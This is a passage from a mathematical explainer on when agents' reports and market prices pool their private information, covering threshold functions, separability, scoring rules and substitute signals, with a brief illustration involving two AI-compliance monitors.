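This question is a threshold, although it looks more complicated than the one about two pairs. The answer is yes exactly when 7x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + x₄ + 2x₅ + 5x₆ is at least 9.

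Thresholds quickly become rare as the number of bits grows. Of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two bits, 14 are thresholds, and the exceptions are parity and matching. With three bits, 104 of the 256 functions are thresholds, and with four, 1,882 of 65,536 are. With five bits, only about one function in 45,000 is a threshold. But people don't choose their questions at random. They often ask whether all, any or most of a set of conditions hold, and those questions are all thresholds.

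### How many rounds it takes

Feigenbaum and colleagues also prove that n agents need at most n rounds to settle a threshold question. An agent's bid in a given round can take only two values, one if its bit is 0 and another if it is 1. We can therefore write the bid as hᵢ + dᵢxᵢ, where everyone can calculate hᵢ and dᵢ from the prior and the earlier prices. The price is the average of these bids:

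price = (1/n) × [(h₁ + d₁x₁) + … + (hₙ + dₙxₙ)].

Each new price therefore gives everyone one linear equation in the unknown bits. If the equation rules out any of the remaining combinations, it reduces the dimension of the set that contains them. For example, combinations spread through three dimensions might lie on a plane after one price and on a line after the next. The dimension starts at n or less and cannot fall below zero, so at most n prices can be informative. This limit holds for any yes-or-no question, but the process always ends at the right answer only for threshold questions.

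Some threshold questions need at least half that many rounds. Feigenbaum and colleagues give the example of adding two numbers with two binary digits each, where each of the four digits is held by a different agent. The question is whether the sum is too large for two digits. This is a threshold question because the high digits count for 2 each, the low digits count for 1 each, and the answer is yes when the total reaches 4.

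The low digits are fair coin flips, but the prior makes the high digits depend on them. If both low digits are 1, they produce a carry, and the high digits are both 0 with probability 1/2 and take each of the other three combinations with probability 1/6. The sum then overflows unless both high digits are 0, so the probability of overflow is 1/2. If the low digits don't produce a carry, the high digits are both 1 with probability 1/2 and take each of the other three combinations with probability 1/6. The sum then overflows only if both high digits are 1, so the probability of overflow is again 1/2. The low digits alone therefore give no information about the answer.

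Suppose the numbers are 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary. Their sum is 4, or 100 in binary, which needs a third digit, so the answer is yes.

| Round | Bids from the low digits (1 and 1) | Bids from the high digits (1 and 0) | Price | What everyone can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.79 and 0.10 | 0.47 | exactly one high digit is 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.375 | both low digits are 1 |
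| 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | the answer is yes |

The first price reveals only how many high digits are 1. If exactly one is 1, the sum overflows only if the low digits produce a carry, so the agents need another informative price to find out whether it does.

Feigenbaum and colleagues repeat this trick for longer numbers. Each new pair of high digits hides the digits below it for another round, so numbers with m digits, held by 2m agents, can take at least m rounds. With n agents, the worst case is therefore between n/2 and n rounds.

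### The assumptions behind the theorem

Feigenbaum and colleagues make several assumptions:

- All agents share the same prior, and their bits together determine the answer.
- Everyone knows what the question is and how the price depends on the bids.
- Each agent bids its true expected value, cares only about its expected payoff, and treats each round as the last.
- Each agent updates by Bayes' rule without mistakes, and it is common knowledge that all agents behave in these ways.
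- Each agent offers exactly one unit of the security in every round, and everyone sees the exact price.

In economic theory, perfectly rational agents who don't mind risk would refuse to trade with one another purely to speculate, even if they had different information. Feigenbaum and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the quantity and assuming that the agents trade. Fixing the quantity also means that everyone knows how much each bid affects the price.

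The two halves of the theorem depend on these assumptions to different degrees. The guarantee for threshold questions also holds for other price rules, as long as agents bid truthfully and the price is a known sum of terms that each rise with one agent's bid. The traps work under a weaker assumption, that an agent's behaviour depends only on its expected value for the security. If every agent bid 0.6 when its expected value was 0.5, the price would be different but just as uninformative. The limit of n rounds depends on the assumptions most, because its proof requires a price that is linear in the bids.

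Adding more observers of the same bits doesn't change which questions are safe, provided everyone knows how many agents see each bit, but letting each agent see more than one bit can change this. In Galanis's hardest market, for example, each trader sees two of the three facts, and ideal traders can then settle whether exactly two of the facts are true, whatever common prior they start with. Ostrovsky (2012) extends the theory to richer signals and to traders who plan ahead.

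The assumption of an exact price matters even for majority questions. Suppose 1,001 agents each hold a fair bit and want to know whether most of the bits are 1. An agent with a 1 puts the probability at about 51.3%, and an agent with a 0 puts it at about 48.7%. Changing one agent's bit changes the average bid by only about 0.0025 cents. With an exact price, everyone could still work out the number of 1s after the first round. But if the market rounds the price to the nearest cent, the price will be 50 cents whenever between about 300 and 700 agents hold a 1, which is almost certain with fair bits. The agents then learn almost nothing from the price and bid as they did before, so the price stays at 50 cents.

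## Does the result extend to numerical answers and strategic agents?

The threshold theorem covers yes-or-no questions, agents who each hold one bit, and traders who bid honestly even when a misleading bid might pay off later. Ostrovsky's (2012) *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* drops all three restrictions. The target can be any number, each agent can know any part of the evidence, and agents may bluff or hold back if that earns them more. Only some targets are still safe under every common prior.

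### How a number can get stuck

Take the connector order again, but ask what it will cost to handle, including any return. Suppose the costs and probabilities are as follows.

| Ordered | Delivered | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 | 1/6 |
| A | B | $60 | 1/3 |
| B | A | $80 | 1/6 |
| B | B | $20 | 1/3 |

If the customer ordered type A, the agent with the order puts a 1/3 chance on $0 and a 2/3 chance on $60, so it expects $40. If the customer ordered type B, the same agent puts a 1/3 chance on $80 and a 2/3 chance on $20, and again expects $40. The agent with the delivery record also expects $40 in both cases. Both agents therefore always report $40, although the cost is never $40.

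To state this in general, Ostrovsky describes an agent's knowledge as a *partition*, which sorts the possible states into groups. The agent learns which group contains the true state and nothing more. In the example there are four states, one for each row. The first agent's partition puts the first two rows in one group and the last two in another. Write Πᵢ(ω) for the group that agent i sees when the true state is ω, and X(ω) for the value of the target in that state. The target is *non-separable* if there are a common prior P and a number v such that

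- P gives some probability to a state in which X(ω) is not v, and
- E[X | Πᵢ(ω)] = v for every agent i and every state ω that is possible under P.

Otherwise the target is *separable*. Ostrovsky adapted this condition from DeMarzo and Skiadas's work on competitive markets. As with the threshold theorem, a single bad prior is enough to make a target non-separable.

Ostrovsky assumes that the agents' pooled information always identifies the true state. Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan (2012), in *Designing Informative Securities*, also allow the state to remain uncertain after pooling. They compare v with the pooled answer instead of the true value, so agents are stuck only if they agree on a number that their combined evidence would change.

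### A test that uses votes

Nobody can check every prior one by one, but Ostrovsky gives an equivalent test. Galanis explains it in terms of votes. For each number v, we try to give every agent a voting rule that depends only on what that agent sees. A vote can be any positive or negative number. The total must be positive whenever the target is above v and negative whenever it is below v. If λᵢ is agent i's rule, the condition is

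(X(ω) − v) × [λ₁(Π₁(ω)) + … + λₙ(Πₙ(ω))] > 0 whenever X(ω) ≠ v.

The target is separable if and only if such rules exist for every v. The votes are only a way to check whether the target is separable, and the agents never cast them.

A sum passes easily. Suppose three departments each know their own spending, and the target is the total. If each department votes its own spending minus v/3, the votes add up to the total minus v, which is positive when the total is above v and negative when it is below. For example, if the departments spent $10, $20 and $40 and v is $60, they vote −10, 0 and 20. The votes add up to 10, and the total of $70 is $10 above v.

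Parity fails. Let Alice vote a₀ or a₁ depending on her coin, and let Bob vote b₀ or b₁. For v = 1/2, the total must be positive when the coins differ and negative when they match:

- a₀ + b₁ > 0 and a₁ + b₀ > 0
- a₀ + b₀ < 0 and a₁ + b₁ < 0

Adding the two conditions in the first line gives a₀ + a₁ + b₀ + b₁ > 0, but adding those in the second gives the same sum < 0, so the conditions cannot all hold. Likewise, the cost of the connector order fails at v = $40 because both mismatches cost more than $40 and both matches cost less.

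Suppose a target passes the test but the agents are stuck at v. Whatever agent i sees, it expects X − v to be zero. Its vote depends only on what it sees, so (X − v) times its vote also averages to zero, and so does the sum of these products over all agents, which is (X − v) times the total vote. But the test makes (X − v) times the total vote positive in every state where X differs from v. At least one such state is possible, so the average must be positive, and the agents cannot be stuck. Conversely, Ostrovsky uses a theorem from linear algebra to show that if no voting rules work for some v, there is a prior that leaves the agents stuck at v.

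When each agent holds one bit, its vote can take only two values, so the total vote is a weighted sum of the bits plus a constant. For a yes-or-no target, the test is then whether the target is a weighted threshold function of the bits, the condition that Feigenbaum and colleagues found.

The table applies the test to some numerical targets, assuming that each agent sees one of the numbers involved.

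| Target | Separable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sum or average | yes | each agent votes its own number, minus its share of v |
| Product of positive numbers | yes | the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms |
| Highest, lowest or median number | yes | for the highest of three, vote 1 if your number is at least v, and −0.4 if not |
| Product of two numbers that can each be 1 or −1 | no | the product is −1 exactly when the numbers differ |
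| Gap between two numbers that can each be 0 or 1 | no | the gap is 1 exactly when the numbers differ |

Revenue, for example, is price times quantity, so it is separable when one agent knows the price and another the quantity. The profit on a bet may not be separable. If one agent knows whether a fund bet on a rise or a fall, and another knows which way the price moved, neither may have any idea whether the fund made money.

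One might hope that a target is safe whenever higher signals can never lower it. An earlier draft of the paper, Ostrovsky (2008), proves this for two agents but gives a counterexample for three. Each agent holds a signal of 1, 2 or 3. The target is 1 if the signals add up to more than 6 and −1 if they add up to less. If they add up to exactly 6, the target is

- −1 for the signals (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2)
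- 1 for the signals (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1)
- 0 for the signals (2, 2, 2).

Raising any signal raises the total, so doing so never lowers the target. But suppose the prior gives probability 1/6 to each of the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3. From its own signal, each agent knows which two signals the others hold, but not who holds which. The target is −1 in one arrangement and 1 in the other, and the two are equally likely, so every agent expects 0.

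### Paying agents for accuracy

So far, we have assumed that the agents report honestly. Robin Hanson's *market scoring rule* gives them a reason to. The organiser writes an opening estimate on a board. Agents take turns to replace the current estimate or leave it alone, and everyone sees each change. Once the true value is known, the organiser scores every estimate and pays each agent the score of its own estimate minus the score of the one it replaced. Ostrovsky reports that Ford, Chevron and General Electric have used markets of this kind internally.

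Under the quadratic rule, an estimate y scores −(x − y)² when the true value is x. Suppose the board shows 0.5 for a yes-or-no question, and an agent who believes the probability of yes is 0.8 changes it to 0.8. If the answer is yes, the agent receives −0.04 + 0.25, or 0.21. If the answer is no, it receives −0.64 + 0.25, or −0.39. Its expected payment is 0.8 × 0.21 − 0.2 × 0.39, or 0.09.

More generally, an agent with belief p who changes the board from y₀ to y expects to receive

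(p − y₀)² − (p − y)².

The agent cannot affect the first term, and the second is smallest when y = p, so an agent who cares only about the current payment does best by reporting its true belief. Economists call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if the true expectation is the only report that maximises the expected score.

Most of the scores cancel when we add up the payments, because each estimate's score is added to one agent's payment and subtracted from the next agent's. The organiser therefore pays the final score minus the opening score in total. For a yes-or-no question that opens at 1/2, this is at most 0.25, however many times the agents change the board.

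These payments reward improving the estimate, which neither coin does by itself, so they don't help Alice and Bob. If the board shows 1/2 and Alice believes 1/2, she expects to lose (y − 1/2)² by changing the board to any other number y. Bob is in the same position, so both leave the board alone.

Alice could still use the board to send a signal. Suppose she writes 0.6 if her coin is a 1 and 0.4 if it is a 0, and Bob understands the code. Bob then knows the answer and changes the board to 0 or 1. He expects to earn 0.26, while Alice expects to lose 0.01. She can't earn the money back once the board is right, so she has no reason to send the signal if she cares only about her own payments.

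### When agents plan ahead

An agent with several turns may do better by being dishonest. It could move the estimate in the wrong direction, let others build on the mistake and then collect a larger payment for correcting it. Ostrovsky cites work by Dimitrov and Sami, who studied a market with independent signals where later payments count as much as earlier ones. They found that honest reporting in every round is generally not an *equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies in which no agent could gain by changing only its own.

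Ostrovsky proves that bluffing cannot keep the board wrong forever if the target is separable. One half of the theorem is stronger than the other.

| | Separable target | Non-separable target |
|---|---|---|
| Common prior | every prior | at least one prior |
| Scoring rule, opening estimate and discounting of later payments | any | any |
| Equilibrium | every equilibrium | at least one equilibrium |
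| Outcome | the board converges to the true value | the board does not converge to the true value |

Here, convergence means that the probability of the board being off by more than any fixed margin, however small, falls towards zero as the rounds continue.

The second half is easy to prove. Take the prior and the number v from the definition of a non-separable target, and suppose that every agent always writes v. Then nobody learns anything from the board or expects to gain by writing another number, so this is an equilibrium.

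To prove the first half, Ostrovsky imagines an onlooker who knows the prior and the agents' strategies but sees only the board. The onlooker's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settle while the target is still uncertain, then, because the target is separable, what some agent sees must change the target's expected value. Ostrovsky shows that this agent could expect to gain at least a fixed amount by correcting the board, whatever number is on it. The same opportunity recurs in every later round, but the organiser's total bill is limited, so agents cannot keep collecting gains of that size. Some agent must therefore be passing up a profit, which is impossible in equilibrium. If the onlooker instead becomes certain of the right value while the board stays wrong, any agent could profit by correcting the board.

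The same theorem holds for a market more like a stock exchange, where some people trade for reasons unrelated to the target and competing dealers set the price.

The guarantee applies only in equilibrium, and according to *Informational Substitutes* (2017), nobody knows whether an equilibrium always exists when the rounds are unlimited and later payments count in full. The guarantee also concerns only the long run. For the stock-exchange model with a fixed number of rounds, Ostrovsky shows that the last price approaches the truth as the number of rounds grows. With several strategic traders, though, the proof needs an extra assumption that rules out cases where a trader's activity keeps prices vastly further from the truth than if that trader had stopped trading.

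The agents also need a common prior. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) gives a version of the two-coin problem without one. One agent initially believes that the coins are twice as likely to differ as to match, and the other believes the reverse. Whatever each agent sees on their coin, the first puts the probability of a match at 1/3 and the second at 2/3. If both are short-sighted, they will keep changing the number on the board between 1/3 and 2/3, and neither will learn anything.

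### Several targets at once

Chen and colleagues prove a matching result for short-sighted agents, who report their current expectations in every round. These agents reach the pooled answer under every common prior if and only if the target is separable, and they do so in a finite number of rounds.

They also study markets that offer several securities at once. Agents then get stuck only if they agree on all the prices, which is harder than agreeing on one. As a result, two securities that can each fail to pool the agents' knowledge when offered alone may succeed when offered together. Chen and colleagues give an example with six states, in which trader 1 learns a letter and trader 2 learns a colour.

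| State | Trader 1 sees | Trader 2 sees | First security pays | Second security pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | red | $0 | $1 |
| 2 | A | blue | $1 | $0 |
| 3 | A | green | $0 | $0 |
| 4 | B | green | $0 | $1 |
| 5 | B | red | $1 | $0 |
| 6 | B | blue | $0 | $0 |

If the market offers only the first security, and states 1, 2, 5 and 6 are equally likely, both traders always value it at 50 cents. The second security fails in the same way when states 1, 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely.

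Suppose the market offers both securities, and all six states are possible. If trader 2 sees red, either security might pay, so it puts a positive price on both. If it sees blue, only the first might pay, and if it sees green, only the second might. Its two prices therefore reveal the colour. Trader 1 already knows the letter, which together with the colour identifies the state. Chen and colleagues show that the pair of securities is separable, so no prior can keep the traders from pooling what they know. Adding a security can therefore solve the problem if the organiser picks the right one.

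### It depends on who sees what

The same question can be safe for one group and unsafe for another, even if their combined evidence is the same. Agents who each see one bit can get stuck on whether exactly two of three bits are 1, but agents who each see the two bits other than their own, as in Galanis's hardest market, cannot. Galanis proves this with votes that work for any v between 0 and 1. An agent votes −1 if it sees two 1s, 4 if it sees one, and −10 if it sees none.

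| Number of 1s | Votes | Total | Exactly two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | no |
| 2 | −1, 4, 4 | 7 | yes |
| 1 | 4, 4, −10 | −2 | no |
| 0 | −10, −10, −10 | −30 | no |

The total is positive exactly when the answer is yes.

Showing agents more evidence never makes a separable target non-separable, because they can ignore the new evidence and vote as before. But more evidence may not help. For the parity of fair coin flips, it makes no difference until one agent sees every flip. Similarly, the problem with the two monitors who always report a 95% chance that an AI agent complied would disappear if one of them could see both the instructions and the actions.

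A question can also become a parity problem even when its wording doesn't suggest one. Chen and colleagues describe a market on whether a candidate will win a presidential election. A local expert knows whether the candidate will win the Iowa caucus. An analyst in Washington knows whether the national result will match the Iowa result, but not what either result will be. If all four combinations of what they know are equally likely, both put the candidate's chance of winning the election at 1/2 in every case. If the analyst instead knew who would win the election, the question would be trivial.

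An organiser usually has to know what each agent can see to know whether a question is safe. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) prove in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* that only two kinds of target are separable however the evidence is divided. One kind takes a particular value in a single state and another value in all the rest, like "are all the bits 1?". The other kind has its highest value in one state, its lowest in another, and the same middle value everywhere else.

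Even a majority question is not on this list. Suppose three bits are either 111, 110, 001 or 000, with equal probability, and the question is whether most of them are 1s. If each agent sees one bit, the first agent's bit gives the answer. Now suppose one agent knows only the third bit, another only whether the first and third bits match, and another only whether the first and second bits match. Together they can work out all three bits, but each always reports a probability of 1/2.

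## When does agreement mean that the agents are right?

For questions that are not thresholds, a consensus may still be the pooled answer, depending on how the private signals relate to the target under the agents' actual prior. Several theorems describe signals for which agreement is enough for the agents to be right. "Right" here means close to the pooled answer, which can itself be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

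### When a second signal is worth less, or more

*Informational Substitutes* gives the example of a commuter who wants to know whether it will rain. She can check a barometer or look for clouds, but once she has done one, the other probably adds less. Such signals are *substitutes*, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already knows the other. Temperature and dew point are *complements*, meaning that each is worth more to someone who already knows the other. Rain is likely when the two are close together, so she learns little from either reading alone.

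To measure what a signal is worth, we can use *entropy*, which is the amount of uncertainty about a quantity. If Y takes each value y with probability p(y), its entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A yes-or-no question with even chances has an entropy of 1 bit. If the chance of yes is 90%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if the answer is certain, it is 0. Write H(Y | X) for the average entropy of Y that remains after someone learns X. The *mutual information* between X and Y is the amount by which learning X reduces the entropy:

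I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

In the two-coin problem, the target is whether the coins differ, and its entropy is 1 bit. Seeing only Alice's coin or only Bob's leaves the probability that they differ at 1/2, so each coin alone carries 0 bits about the target. Both coins together determine the target, so the pair carries 1 bit.

*Interaction information* is the amount by which one signal's worth falls when you already know the other:

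I(X₁; X₂; Y) = I(X₁; Y) − I(X₁; Y | X₂).

For the coins, the interaction information is 0 − 1, or −1 bit. A positive number means the signals are substitutes and a negative number means they are complements, though some authors use the opposite sign. The value of the two signals together is the sum of their separate values minus the interaction information.

| Signals and target | First signal | Second signal, if you know the first | Both | Interaction information |
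|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents see the same fair coin. Is it a 1? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each agent has its own 70% reliable sensor. Is the machine faulty? | 0.119 | 0.100 | 0.219 | 0.019 |
| Each agent has its own fair coin. Is at least one a 1? | 0.311 | 0.500 | 0.811 | −0.189 |
| Each agent has its own fair coin. Do they differ? | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

All values are in bits. The sensor row assumes that the machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound and that the sensors err independently.

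Substitutes guarantee that the agents won't settle on a false consensus. Complements remove that guarantee, but they don't always lead to a false consensus. For example, the coins in the third row are complements, yet the agents' first reports on that question reveal both coins.

### Why near-agreement is enough for some signals

Kong and Schoenebeck prove such a guarantee for signals that are independent given the outcome. The sensors meet this condition because, if you already know that the machine is faulty, seeing one sensor's reading doesn't help you predict the other's. The coins don't meet it. They are independent to begin with, but once you know that they differ, you can infer Bob's coin from Alice's.

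Suppose n agents take turns to speak, and let H be everything they have said so far. An outsider has heard H but has no private signal. The agents are in near-agreement if each one's signal would tell this outsider at most ε more bits about the target:

I(Xᵢ; Y | H) ≤ ε for every agent i.

Each agent's belief is then close to the outsider's on average, so the agents' beliefs are close to one another. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if the signals are independent given the outcome, n agents in near-agreement have at most nε bits of information left to pool. For example, five agents in near-agreement with ε = 0.01 have at most 0.05 bits left to pool.

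The proof relies on the fact that interaction information is symmetric in its three variables, so we can also write it as

I(X₁; X₂; Y) = I(X₁; X₂) − I(X₁; X₂ | Y).

If the signals are independent given Y, the last term is zero, so the interaction information cannot be negative, because mutual information never is. Two signals together are therefore worth at most the sum of their separate values. Adding agents one at a time gives the same result for any number of agents.

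The conversation does not disturb this. What an agent says depends only on its own signal and on what it has already heard, so each statement narrows down the speaker's signal without creating a link to anyone else's. The signals are still independent given the outcome after any H, and so

I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y | H) ≤ I(X₁; Y | H) + … + I(Xₙ; Y | H) ≤ nε.

For the two coins, both terms in the middle are 0 while the left side is 1, so the inequality fails.

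The theorem holds whether the agents state exact beliefs, say only "high", "medium" or "low", or say anything else that depends on their signals, provided they end in near-agreement. If they state exact beliefs in turn, a single round pools everything.

The same quantities determine when an agent in a market profits most from revealing its signal. Kong and Schoenebeck show that under a market scoring rule that uses the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, an agent who reveals its signal expects to earn I(Xᵢ; Y | H). Suppose Alice can trade before Bob, after him or both, and Bob will reveal his signal. If their signals are independent given the outcome, she does best to reveal hers at once, before Bob's makes it less valuable. With the two coins, she earns nothing by going first and 1 bit by waiting. This assumes that the agents can announce their coins as well as their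 beliefs, since otherwise she would learn nothing from Bob's report of 1/2.

### Adding up the evidence

When signals are independent given the target, a simple formula using *log-odds* gives the pooled answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 1/2, positive above that and negative below it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes log-odds as units of the strength of evidence, because they turn Bayes' rule into addition. An agent's log-odds are the prior log-odds plus a term for what it has seen.

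Chu and Shen consider a machine that is faulty with probability 1/2. It has three sensors, each 70% reliable and each read by a different agent. An agent whose sensor shows a fault reports a 0.7 probability that the machine is faulty (+0.85 in log-odds), and an agent whose sensor shows no fault reports 0.3 (−0.85).

| Sensors that show a fault | Sum of log-odds | Pooled probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
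| 3 | 2.54 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 1 | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| 0 | −2.54 | 0.07 |

When the sensors split two to one, two opposing readings cancel out and leave the evidence of a single sensor. When all three show a fault, the pooled probability of a fault is higher than any agent's report, so an average of the reports would be too low.

If the agents also share some evidence, each report already includes it, and simply adding the log-odds would count it n times. We have to subtract the extra copies. Let p₀ be the probability given only the prior and the shared evidence. Chu and Shen call the corrected rule *corrected Bayesian pooling*:

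log-odds(pooled) = log-odds(p₁) + … + log-odds(pₙ) − (n − 1) × log-odds(p₀).

With an even prior and no shared evidence, the log-odds of p₀ are 0, so there is nothing to subtract. Suppose instead that everyone has seen the result of a 75% reliable inspection, which found a fault, so p₀ is 0.75. Two agents whose sensors show a fault now report 0.875, and a third whose sensor shows none reports 0.5625. Adding their log-odds gives a pooled probability of about 0.98 without the correction and 0.875 with it.

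The formula also goes wrong when the private signals overlap. In an example from Neyman, someone will flip a coin tomorrow whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see the coin land heads once today, and both report a 2/3 chance of heads tomorrow. The pooled answer is also 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips.

Adding the log-odds gives 4/5, which is too high in both cases. Even the two separate flips are not independent given tomorrow's result, because both depend on the coin's bias, which a single flip tomorrow won't fully reveal. Someone who knew only that both experts said 2/3 could not tell which answer was correct.

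### Evidence that overlaps

Kong and Schoenebeck's condition excludes much ordinary evidence. For instance, two monitors that read the same unreliable log are not independent given the truth, because they share every mistake in the log. But they can't fail to pool their information, because the second has no information that the first lacks. Frongillo and colleagues found a condition for two agents that covers this case.

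Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, even when the second signal is worth less than the first. In one example, Alice and Bob see the same fair coin toss, and each also gets a private bit. The private bits match 90% of the time after heads and 10% of the time after tails. Alice and Bob estimate the probability that the bits differ. Both say 10% after heads and 90% after tails, so they agree from the start, although pooling their private bits would settle the question.

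With no signal, the best estimate has an expected squared error of 0.25. One agent's signal reduces this to 0.09, and adding the other's reduces it to 0. The first signal therefore reduces the error by 0.16 and the second by 0.09, so returns diminish. But most of the first signal's value comes from the coin toss, which both agents know. Setting that toss aside, the private bits are nearly the same as in the two-coin problem.

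Frongillo and colleagues therefore require returns to diminish in every part of the problem. Pick any set S of signals that Alice might have and any set T that Bob might have, and suppose that everyone knows the true signals are in these sets. Let err(…) be the expected squared error of the best estimate from the listed signals. The signals are *rectangle substitutes* if, for every S and T,

err(X₂) − err(X₁, X₂) ≤ err(no signals) − err(X₁).

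The left side is the value of Alice's signal to someone who has Bob's, and the right side is its value to someone who doesn't. The name comes from picturing Alice's signals as rows and Bob's as columns, so that S and T mark out a rectangle. Any conversation narrows the possibilities to one of these rectangles. In the example, the condition fails in the rectangle where both know the toss was heads, because the left side is 0.09 there and the right side is 0.

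Now let a and b be the agents' estimates at the end of a conversation. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if the signals are rectangle substitutes and

¼ E[(a − b)²] ≤ ε,

then each agent's expected squared distance from the pooled answer is at most 10ε^(1/3).

To prove this, they divide the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If the estimates are close, they usually fall in the same interval, so telling Bob which interval contains Alice's estimate would hardly change his own. Anyone who knows the interval knows Alice's estimate to within its width, so learning her exact signal would help them only slightly more. Because the signals are substitutes, her signal adds no more than that for Bob, so he has little left to learn. Narrower intervals leave less for her signal to add, but they also make the estimates more likely to fall in different intervals. Balancing these two errors gives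 the cube root.

Agents who agree exactly are therefore exactly right, but approximate agreement guarantees accuracy only loosely. To ensure an expected squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points, the agents' estimates would typically have to be within about 0.006 points of each other.

Frongillo and colleagues get a much better guarantee from a simpler procedure. If both agents announce their first estimates, rounded to the nearest percentage point, and then update, each has an expected squared error of at most 0.0001, or a typical error of at most one point. Their condition also rules out the examples that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed, in which agents repeat the same number for several rounds and then change it together. If the signals miss the condition by a small amount δ, the error bound rises by only δ.

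Signals that are independent given the outcome can fail this test when we measure value by squared error. *Informational Substitutes* gives an example, restated here with sensors. Suppose a machine is sound with probability 90%, and two independent sensors are each 80% reliable. One fault reading lowers the probability that the machine is sound to 69%, but two lower it to 36%, so a fault becomes more likely than not. The first sensor reduces the expected squared error by 0.015 and the second by a further 0.019, so the second is worth more.

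The first sensor is worth 0.105 bits and the second 0.085. *Informational Substitutes* proves that signals of this kind are always substitutes under the logarithmic score. Frongillo and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for a logarithmic measure of error, with a slightly weaker bound. That version covers both independent sensors and monitors that read the same log.

### What agreement guarantees under any prior

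*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker guarantee that holds for any common prior. When two ideal agents agree, their shared estimate is at least as accurate as the best linear function of their combined evidence.

The reason is similar to the one for threshold questions. Suppose the agents are stuck at one number, but a weighted sum of their evidence would predict the target better. Then the sum must be correlated with the target, so at least one agent's part of it must be too. But that agent could use its part to improve its own estimate, so it would not be stuck.

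For the two coins, the best linear function is the constant 1/2, so the guarantee holds but is useless.

Collina and colleagues extend this beyond linear functions with a *weak-learning* condition on a class of functions that use both agents' evidence. Whenever a function in the class beats the best constant guess, some function of one agent's evidence alone must also beat it, even if only slightly. If the condition holds, agents who agree are at least as accurate as the best function in the class. Parity fails the condition because a function of both coins is always right, but no function of one coin beats guessing.

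Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) describe weak learning as the most general of these conditions in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*. They prove that it holds only in problems where a short conversation could have led to a nearly optimal decision anyway, no matter how much evidence each agent has.

Without such a condition, agents can agree on a very poor action. Bedaywi and colleagues construct problems in which two agents agree at once on which action is best, but that action earns at most 2^(−c/2). Here the highest possible reward is 1, and c is the number of bits in the shortest conversation that would lead to the right decision. If c is 10, the agreed action earns at most about 3% of the maximum. They also show that agreement that would survive any further exchange earns at least 2^(−c/2), but reaching it can take far more communication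 than revealing the evidence.

### How much the reports leave out

These theorems say when agents lose little or nothing, but not how much they lose otherwise. Chu and Shen measure this with the *reporting loss*. Let S now stand for the information that everyone shares, U for all the private signals, and P for the agents' exact belief reports. The reporting loss is

I(Y; U | S, P) = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U).

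This quantity is the information about the answer that someone who already had the shared information and the reports would still gain from the private signals. It equals the difference in expected logarithmic loss between the best forecast from the reports and the best forecast from the signals.

The reporting loss is 0 for the three sensors, because we can compute the pooled answer from the reports. For the two coins, the loss is 1 bit, because the signals determine the answer but the reports leave one bit of uncertainty about it. Chu and Shen use natural logarithms, so they give this loss as log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

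The loss can also fall between these extremes. When Alice and Bob both see the coin toss as well as their private bits, their reports of 10% or 90% reveal the toss but not the bits, and the loss is 0.47 bits.

Reporting loss describes a single round of reports. In the overflow example from Feigenbaum and colleagues, the loss is positive because the first reports contain no information about the low digits, but the agents still reach the answer if they keep reporting.

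The loss also depends on how uncertain the target was to begin with. The two monitors that always report a 95% chance that an AI agent complied have a reporting loss of only 0.29 bits. That is small compared with the loss in the coin example, but it is all the initial uncertainty about whether the agent complied, and their reports remove none of it.

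## Is the failure only a coincidence of special probabilities?

Alice and Bob learn nothing from each other's reports because their coins are exactly fair. Suppose instead that each coin lands heads with probability 0.6. If Alice has heads, the coins differ only if Bob has tails, so she reports 0.4. If she has tails, she reports 0.6. Bob does the same, so anyone who knows the prior can work out both coins from the two reports. Even the average report is enough to tell whether the coins differ, because it is 0.5 when they differ and 0.4 or 0.6 when they match.

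Every question that isn't a threshold has some prior under which honest agents fail to pool their knowledge, but perhaps the failure requires such an exact balance of probabilities that real groups can ignore it.

### How rare the bad priors are

For two coins, we can find all the bad priors that give every case some probability. Let p₀₁ be the probability that Alice has a 0 and Bob a 1, and so on. Alice's report is the same for both sides of her coin only if p₀₁p₁₁ = p₁₀p₀₀, and Bob's only if p₁₀p₁₁ = p₀₁p₀₀. Both must hold for the agents to be stuck, since if either report varied, the other agent could learn the answer from it. Together the two conditions give

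p₀₀ = p₁₁ and p₀₁ = p₁₀.

We can choose three of the four probabilities freely, which fixes the fourth, but these conditions leave only one free choice. The bad priors therefore form a line in a three-dimensional space, and a prior picked at random would almost certainly not lie on it.

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found the same for two agents in general. They proved that, with probability 1, the agents reach the pooled answer in a single step of their procedure.

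Ostrovsky explains why in terms of a *generic* prior, which has no exact coincidences among its probabilities. There are only finitely many sets of states that an agent could consider possible. Under a generic prior, any two sets that leave the answer open give different expected values, so an agent's report reveals exactly which states it still considers possible.

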